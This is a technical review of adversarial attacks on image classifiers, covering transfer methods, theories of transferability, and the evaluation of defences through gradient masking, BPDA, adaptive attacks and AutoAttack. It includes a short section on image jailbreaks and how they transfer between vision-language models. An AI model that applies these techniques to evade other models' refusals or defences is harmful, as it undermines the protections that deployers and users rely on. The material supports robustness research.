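instead of at x_t. If the image is about to overshoot a peak, the gradient beyond the peak already points back. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) gives this ability to look ahead as the method's purpose. The distance depends on how an implementation scales g. With the ℓ1 normalisation above, the entries of g for a 150,528-value image average less than 0.0001 over ten steps, and the look-ahead is far smaller than one pixel level. An implementation has to scale g up for it to matter. In Wang and colleagues' test, it added less than two points to MI-FGSM's average.

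### Looking for flat regions

Variance tuning corrects each gradient with the help of others from nearby. It computes the difference between the average gradient in a neighbourhood of the image and the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big] - \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

VMI-FGSM adds V(x_t) to the current gradient before the momentum update. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the two copies of the current gradient cancel, so the attack follows the neighbourhood's average gradient. A slope that exists only at one point has little influence on that average. With 20 sampled neighbours, a common setting, ten steps require about 210 gradients instead of ten.

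Later attacks search explicitly for flat maxima, regions where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Suppose the loss is 10 at one candidate image but only 1 at two points sampled near it, while at another candidate and two points near it the loss is 6. BIM ranks the first candidate higher, but an attack that averages the loss over all three points ranks the second higher, by 6 to 4. If the victim's loss landscape is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, the second candidate is more likely to still have a high loss on the victim.

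The RAP attack (reverse adversarial perturbation) maximises the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), penalises the length of the gradient at nearby points. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, combined the two ideas in an early version of the attack now called MEF (maximin expected flatness). It maximises

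$$\mathbb{E}(L) - \lambda\,\sigma(L)$$

where 𝔼(L) and σ(L) are the mean and standard deviation of the loss at points around the image. Before measuring, it moves each sampled point a short way towards a lower value of this objective, so that the attack has to raise the worst parts of the neighbourhood. Finding that direction would normally take extra gradients, but the attack estimates it from gradients left over from earlier steps. Qiu and colleagues proved that RAP and PGN are special cases of their method.

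The name may overstate the role of flatness. Qiu and colleagues set λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, or about 0.0006, so the penalty on uneven losses was tiny. Most of the benefit probably came from raising the loss at the nearby points where it was lowest. Flatness alone would not help, because a region where the loss is low everywhere is also flat. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) identifies keeping the loss high while making the region flat as the main difficulty.

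### Changing the picture at every step

Input-transformation attacks compute the gradient on altered copies of the image. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. The scale-invariant method averages gradients over copies scaled to different brightness levels, and Admix blends in a faint image from another class. Block shuffle and rotation cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them.

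The idea resembles expectation over transformation, but the variation stands in for a change of model rather than a change of camera position. If a perturbation works only when a patch of fur is at exact coordinates, it depends on how the surrogate processes those coordinates. Resizing the image during the attack favors perturbations that rely on less specific features, which another network is more likely to use. Models also differ in which parts of an image influence them most, and shuffling blocks of the image makes the surrogate's attention more consistent between copies.

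OPS, the highest-scoring attack in this group, combines transformations of the image with random perturbations. The table compares its results with those of the gradient-based attacks, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "ViT" is a standard vision transformer. The last column is calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures for the other 12 models.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Average, 13 models | Average without ResNet-50 |
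|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0% | 66.5% | 15.4% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

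All the iterative attacks had nearly perfect success on the surrogate, so white-box success reveals almost nothing about transfer.

### Attacking features instead of the answer

Cross-entropy is computed from the network's final output, which fully reflects the surrogate's own way of combining evidence. Middle layers respond to features such as textures and parts of objects, which different networks are more likely to share. Feature-level attacks therefore use a loss computed on a middle layer.

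The intermediate level attack (ILA) takes an existing adversarial example and increases the difference it makes at one chosen layer. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) is more selective. It masks random parts of the picture many times and averages the gradient with respect to each feature. The masking tends to cancel gradients that depend on accidental details, and leaves large weights on features that matter to the object. If F_k is the value of feature k and w_k its weight, the attack lowers

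$$\sum_k w_k\,F_k(x')$$

On VGG-16, ILA succeeded on 68.7% of the images and FIA on 71.2%, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM. On ViT, both were slightly worse than MI-FGSM, at 12.8% and 12.6%. The features they disturbed may be common among convolutional networks but less useful to a transformer. A newer method, BFA, is designed to suppress the features specific to the surrogate and strengthen the rest. Its success rate was 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT.

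### Better surrogates, and more of them

An attacker can also change the surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its predictions agree more closely with those of an independently trained "witness" model. Perturbations from the aligned surrogate transferred better across a range of attacks, even when the witness had the same architecture as the surrogate. Adversarial training, which makes a network more robust, can also make it a better surrogate for attacking other models, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025). Adversarially trained networks rely on more meaningful parts of the picture, while ordinary networks rely on small local details that other architectures may ignore.

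An ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of K models,

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)$$

with weights w_k that add up to 1, and computed the cross-entropy loss from the result. A perturbation that exploits one network's quirk gains little if the others contradict it, whereas one that fools all of them probably exploits something more general. When they held out Inception v3 and attacked three other networks together, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of the images. With any one of those three as the surrogate, the rate was between 53.6% and 69.8%. Averaging probabilities or losses instead of logits was consistently less effective.

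The same approach worked against three networks that had been trained on adversarial examples from several models and were then among the most robust available for ImageNet. Attacks computed on a single surrogate had fooled the most resistant of these networks on less than 16% of the images. With six surrogates and 20 steps, MI-FGSM fooled the three networks on 23.3% to 40.3% of the images. The method won both attack contests in the 2017 NIPS competition.

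Wang and colleagues combined four convolutional surrogates. The basic ensemble attack had an average success rate of 52.2% on the nine other models, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM using ResNet-50 alone. OPS averaged 87.7% on the same nine models with only one surrogate, so a better search improved transfer more than adding surrogates did.

### Reading the averages

The 13-model averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which raises the iterative attacks' averages more than FGSM's. FGSM leads BIM by 2.6 points with ResNet-50 included and by 7.0 points without it. The problem is worse in the ensemble test, where four of the 13 models are surrogates. The basic ensemble's published average is 66.8%, nearly 15 points above its average on unseen models.

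Wang and colleagues also count every wrong label on an attacked image as a success, whether or not the victim would have classified the original correctly. The adversarially trained model misclassified 40.0% of the FGSM images, 39.7% of the BIM images and 40.6% of the MI-FGSM images. Because the attacks are so different, these similar rates suggest that the model would have misclassified many of the original images too. This way of counting should inflate the success rates much less on ViT, where BIM's rate was only 7.5% with any existing errors included. It also doesn't explain why FGSM transferred better than BIM, because Dong and colleagues found the same order on images that every model classified correctly before the attack.

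Many newer attacks did not beat older ones. In Wang and colleagues' results, ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM had lower averages than it did, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. Several input-transformation attacks also had lower averages than DEM, an early extension of DIM that averaged 68.1%. These attacks had looked like improvements partly because their inventors left strong, closely related methods out of their comparisons. Some compared input transformations only with gradient-based attacks, which are usually weaker.

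Other choices can distort a comparison. The widely used torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different networks. Some researchers test images with fractional pixel values that ordinary image files can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them and reporting the computation used. Their own test fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so the attack that performs best in it may be a poor choice for someone with little computing time. AttackBench gives every attack the same limit on passes through the network.

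### Why should there be anything to transfer?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

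for some ρ > 0. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A faint texture could be useful without being robust, because it helps to identify cats in ordinary photographs but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn such features along with ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same ones, and an attack on those features will fool both.

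In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. When the classes were chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

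One objection is that some visible, robust features might have leaked into the perturbations. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues gave all images from a given class the same wrong label. Learning the visible features would then lower the score on normal pictures, because those features would consistently predict the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7% on normal pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on pictures relabelled in this way with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples computed on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures. We would expect this pattern if shared features cause transfer, though five architectures is a small sample. They also cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a network couldn't learn to classify well from them, so some adversarial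 examples must have another cause.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the gradients. Suppose an attacker takes an ℓ2 step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient ĝ. If g is the victim's gradient and θ is the angle between the two, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

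With ε = 0.2, a victim gradient of length 5 and cos θ = 0.3, the victim's loss rises by 0.3. A white-box attacker, for whom cos θ = 1, would raise it by 1.0. Transfer therefore depends on both the steepness of the victim's loss and the alignment of the gradients. If its loss is steep enough, a victim can be easier to fool than the surrogate, as VGG-16 was for FGSM, although VGG-16 may also have made more mistakes on clean images.

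Their third factor is how much retraining the surrogate on different examples of the same kind changes its loss. A complex model's loss changes more, so a peak in it is less likely to exist in another model's loss. They tested this with several kinds of classifier on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, training a simpler and a more complex version of each. The simpler versions were generally better surrogates, and on the digits they worked about as well with a fifth of the training data. Attacks also tended to transfer better when the surrogate's and target's gradients were more closely aligned. The neural networks had only two hidden layers, so these results are weak evidence about large image classifiers.

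### Evidence that separates the explanations

The relabelling experiment favours shared features as the explanation for transfer, because neither aligned gradients nor flat maxima give a reason to expect that a network trained on perturbed dogs relabelled as cats could learn to recognise real cats.

BIM and MEF used the same surrogate and budget on the same images, yet fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% and 95.3% of them, so shared features can't explain everything. The way an attack searches must matter too. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, since MEF also computes many more gradients. But extra computation can't be the whole reason, because Qiu and colleagues' version transferred better than the previous best attack with half the computation. According to the 2023 paper on PGN, the link between flatness and transfer lacked a theory. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates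 for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has since supplied an upper bound on an attack's expected failure on victims, which depends on its success on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss there, how much surrogates and victims differ, and some statistical terms.

Flatness doesn't account for this difference between models. The same MEF images fooled ViT much less often than they fooled VGG-16. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between programs that detect faked pictures depended mainly on the pairing of surrogate and victim. A shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a Carlini–Wagner attack combined with expectation over transformation. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't prove that the victim is robust, since an attack can fail because the surrogate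 is a poor match.

Attacks computed on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better, but this does little to show whether shared features or smoother losses are responsible. Ilyas and colleagues would expect the result because these surrogates rely more on robust features that other networks also use. Demontis and colleagues would predict it too if the surrogates also have smoother losses. The two explanations are compatible. Shared features give two models a common weakness and can make their gradients align, while the flatness of a model's loss affects whether an attack on it finds that weakness or one specific to that model.

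It is less clear why the models develop the same fragile features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that networks trained on similar data pack their features together in similar ways, so the same features interfere with one another. This would add a mechanism inside the network to Ilyas and colleagues' account, which concerns the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that this packing, called superposition, could be the primary explanation for adversarial examples, but notes that no explanation is widely accepted yet.

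### Making the victim give a chosen answer

Targeted attacks transfer much less often, because both models have to make the same specific mistake. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. "Adv. trained" means the adversarially trained victim.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-university | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
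| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Learn to transform | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 0.2% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% |

The self-university attack optimises the whole image and a random crop together. It always worked on the surrogate but almost never on another model, which is extreme overfitting. The logit attack raises the target class's raw score. Clean feature mixup blends features from ordinary images into the surrogate's middle layers during the attack, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact pattern of features. The everywhere attack applies the target to many small regions, in case the victim model responds to a different part of the image than the surrogate does.

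Learn to transform, which chooses a combination of image transformations at each step, was designed for untargeted attacks but beat the specialised targeted methods on both VGG-16 and ViT. OPS's success rate on VGG-16 fell from 98.8% to 19.7%, but it was the only attack in the table with any real success on the adversarially trained model, at 45.2%. That result is more convincing than the untargeted figures for the same model, because the model's ordinary mistakes would seldom land on the chosen class.

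The choice of features may matter more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found a relationship between fragile features and the robust ones that people can recognise, and used it to build targeted attacks that transferred well. A perturbation that contains some of the target class's recognisable features is more likely to lead two networks to the same wrong answer.

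### Medical images and vision-language models

High transfer rates on medical images can be misleading. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven networks on skin, tissue, eye and chest images. As the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the average transfer success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% among convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% among transformers. Curl and colleagues concluded that success has little to do with the size of the perturbation.

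A simpler explanation is that the networks were already misclassifying the images before the attack. They were trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the medical images, and the success rate counted every wrong answer. This would also explain why FGSM and VMI-FGSM both had transfer rates of about 81%, even though Wang and colleagues found a large gap between them. The ensemble attack reached 92.3%, but it used gradients from all the models in a family, apparently including the victim. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how easily an attack would transfer between working diagnostic systems.

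A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its makers trained it to refuse. Text jailbreaks transfer between language models, and adversarial images transfer between classifiers, but two research groups couldn't get image jailbreaks to transfer between vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attributes the failure to where the attack operates. Pixels and words are the same for every model, but each model represents them internally in its own way, so an attack that depends on one model's representation may not work on another model.

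In the paper's experiments, attacks on the internal representations of language models succeeded on the attacked model but did not transfer to others. Attacks in the shared input space did transfer between vision-language models, as did attacks on internal representations when the two models represented images similarly enough. An attack is therefore more likely to fool an unfamiliar vision-language model if that model shares components or training with the one on which the attack was computed. Makers of commercial models often don't disclose these details.

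## How are attacks used to test defences, and why have tests gone wrong?

Researchers test a defence by attacking it. An adversarial example within the perturbation budget proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because a better attack might succeed. The accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

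Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, but a proof can supply a lower bound. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on an MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 pixel scale, and it still classified 93.96% of the test images correctly. Its developers had already proved that no attack within that budget could push its accuracy below 93.32%. Its worst-case accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which differ by 64 of the 10,000 test images.

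Proofs of this kind are called certified robustness. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues noted that most certification methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best uncertified defences often appeared to resist far larger perturbations. A certificate also covers only the images that someone has checked, not new ones. The verification software can have bugs too, and Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a study that found them in three established programs. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. For most models, an attack is therefore the only available test, and a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

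### Gradient masking

Carlini and Wagner designed their 2016 attacks to defeat defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to make networks robust. They urged anyone proposing a defence to test it against a strong attack, and by 2018 tests with iterative attacks were standard. New defences appeared to pass these tests, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many had passed because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

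They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows directly from a defence's design, and found that it took three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative or that causes numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code as it was, so the gradient is zero.
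- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random size may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run many computations in a row, such as a long clean-up of the image before classification. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the stages. Fifty stages with a slope of 0.5 give a total of about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty with a slope of 2 give about 10¹⁵.

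Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods resisted white-box attackers, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

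The table gives five of the results. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, except for the image transformations, where the attack had an ℓ2 budget.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy reported by its authors | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
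| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The model with the encoding was trained on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, and it never learned to resist a stronger one.

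### Replacing a useless gradient

An evaluator who knows how a defence works can often get around the masking. Suppose the defence first processes the image with a function g, such as rounding or compression, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. The processed image must resemble the original, or the classifier would make mistakes on clean pictures. The evaluator can therefore run the whole defence as usual but compute the gradient as if g did nothing:

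$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

This is the simplest case of backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.53 and 0.531 would then both reach the classifier as 0.5, so the true gradient is zero. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as the rounded value rises, BPDA uses 2 as the gradient and keeps raising the pixel. The loss stays the same until the pixel passes 0.55. The classifier then receives 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the loss rises by about 0.2. A budget of 0.031 is enough, because it lets the pixel reach 0.561.

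If g changes the image more drastically, the evaluator replaces it in the gradient calculation with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt step from zero to one with a gradual slope, but only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Using the smooth version in the forward pass too was much less effective or failed entirely, presumably because the attack was then optimising against a different model. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

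To test a randomised defence, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws. This is expectation over transformation, applied to the defence's own randomness instead of changing camera views. The inventors of random resizing had attacked their defence using a small, fixed set of resizings, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range and made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer for every image, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

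Long clean-up procedures need a different approach. If some images pass through the clean-up unchanged, the attacker can search only among those and leave the clean-up out of the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that a trained image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's digits, which a perfect clean-up would have left unchanged. The real clean-up was imperfect and altered them, so the researchers turned to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images. Defense-GAN was the defence they broke only partly, because of this error in its clean-up.

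### Signs that a test has failed

Masking often leaves traces in a defence's own test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to find an adversarial example, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
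- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although it allows every perturbation that the smaller one did.
- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none.

The thermometer encoding paper contained one of these signs of masking. Its white-box attack left the adversarially trained model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on a different model lowered it to 67%. Readers could have concluded that the white-box attack was failing. It is less safe to conclude that a defence showing none of the signs is free of masking, since Athalye and colleagues caution that their list may not cover every case.

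Masking can also be accidental. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network with such large logits that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so it looked robust. The same attack cut accuracy to 41.2% when it used the logit-difference ratio as its loss. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, also largely restored the effect of ordinary PGD.

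### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist of common mistakes. It begins with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A fixed set of numbers added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

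The main recommendations for the test itself are:

- Attack the complete defence, including any processing of the image, and adapt the loss to it.
- Report accuracy on clean images, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless.
- Plot the success rate against the budget, and extend the plot until the attack always succeeds.
- Use attacks that differ from one another more than BIM and PGD do.
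- Include an attack that uses no gradients, one that sees only the predicted class, and one computed on a similar model.
- Don't rely on the attack that the model saw during training.
- Check that more steps don't help, and try several step sizes and random starts.
- Run the attack on the same model without the defence. If it fails there too, the attack itself is at fault.
- Publish the code and the trained model.

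The last item saves other researchers a great deal of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them.

Under the checklist, an image also counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they fool the model on eight images, so its robust accuracy is at most 20%.

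Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all.

### Why each defence needs its own attack

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Almost no papers proposing defences tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and three colleagues checked whether these tests had become reliable by attacking 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already faced some adaptive attack. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. They had chosen the defences beforehand to cover a range of ideas, so they did not select only those that failed.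 The teams behind 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They attributed the failures to mistakes in method, such as reusing an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss stays flat over very short distances and then jumps. The gradient gives no information about these jumps. The defence's designers had reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using it kept 50.0% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with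 400 steps instead of the original 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps, which smoothed out the jumps. This took two million gradients per image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Other defences failed for different reasons. One, based on error-correcting codes, applied an exponential to its outputs and then a logarithm. The two cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed both operations. Another defence combined three networks with random sampling. When its MNIST version classified the same unaltered test image repeatedly, it was wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the model made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, 45 attempts would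 produce at least one mistake about 90% of the time.

Some of the original tests used a loss that did not measure what the attacker wanted. If the model correctly classifies the image with the highest loss, the attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser, and extra steps or restarts won't help. The evaluator has to notice this and write a different loss.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The failures they describe support the first conclusion. The second is a stronger claim that can now be tested.

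### AutoAttack

Also in 2020, Croce and Hein proposed a standard test that needs no adjustment by the user. They did not intend it to replace adaptive attacks, only to set a minimum that every new defence should pass. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which is untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with the logit-difference ratio, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
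- FAB, or fast adaptive boundary, a minimum-norm attack that uses the gradients of the logits and is aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores and tries up to 5,000 changes per image.

Each run of FAB and the two versions of Auto-PGD takes 100 steps. Using several attacks matters because a defence that stops one often fails to stop another. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% accuracy, Square Attack left 35.8%, and both Auto-PGD with the logit-difference ratio and FAB left 0.0%. The accuracy originally reported for that defence under attack was 31.4%.

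Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these, 49 always gave the same answer for the same image. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original paper's figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's and came from 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

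The testing errors were large enough to change which defences looked best. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for the older, adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 26.9% for the newer network and 44.0% for the older one. Several other defences that had appeared to improve on adversarial training were also weaker than the older network.

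*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed budgets, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and gave two figures for each: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. The second figure can reflect an adaptive attack that reduces accuracy further than AutoAttack does. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench leaves out undefended models, so readers have to look elsewhere to see how much a defence lowers ordinary accuracy.

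### Where the standard test falls short

Standard AutoAttack is poorly suited to testing randomised defences. One of its attacks, FAB, returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct classification. Another, Auto-PGD, can step in the wrong direction if it relies on a gradient from one random draw. Croce and Hein made a separate version that leaves out FAB, averages 20 gradients at each step, and accepts a change from Square Attack only if it helps on average over 20 tries. In each of nine tests of randomised defences, this version produced a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases.

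Test-time defences alter the image or the model during classification. Many run an optimisation of their own, which can make gradients vanish or add randomness. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues that broke nine of these defences. Diffusion purification defends a classifier by adding noise to an image and removing it with an image generator. In the research that Talluri reviews, its apparent robustness also collapsed once evaluators computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

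AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of ordinary-looking models. Talluri cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by dealing with "imbalanced gradients", in which one part of the loss overwhelms another.

Results for the k-winners-take-all defence show how much a tailored attack can add to standard ones. On one network with this defence, FAB fooled the model on no extra images, Auto-PGD left 32% to 40% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.4%. Square Attack is a black-box attack, and the fact that it beat every white-box one is a clear sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack, which combines these attacks, left 18.5%, showing that the reported 52.4% was far too high. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defence, but their tailored attack left only 0.16%, which suggests that even 18.5% was much too high.

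### One budget or the whole curve?

A leaderboard that uses one perturbation budget can mislead even when every attack works properly. Suppose model A keeps 50% accuracy at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while model B keeps 48% and 35%. A ranks higher at the standard budget of 8/255, but most people would probably prefer B.

*Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, compares defences by their whole robustness curves, which show accuracy at every perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks suit this because one run covers every budget, whereas AutoAttack must be rerun for each one.

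They built the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using AttackBench's optimality score. Under ℓ2, a combination limited to 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at a single budget. With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method. Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's curve by running it at about ten budgets and joining the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve dips below a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The comparison at the standard budgets avoids this problem, though it suits AutoAttack better, since the combinations were not tuned for any one budget:

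| Norm | Models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A stronger attack leaves the model with lower accuracy. For a single ℓ∞ budget, which many papers report, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the new combination. The new combination's clearest gains are under ℓ2, where it cut one ImageNet model's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

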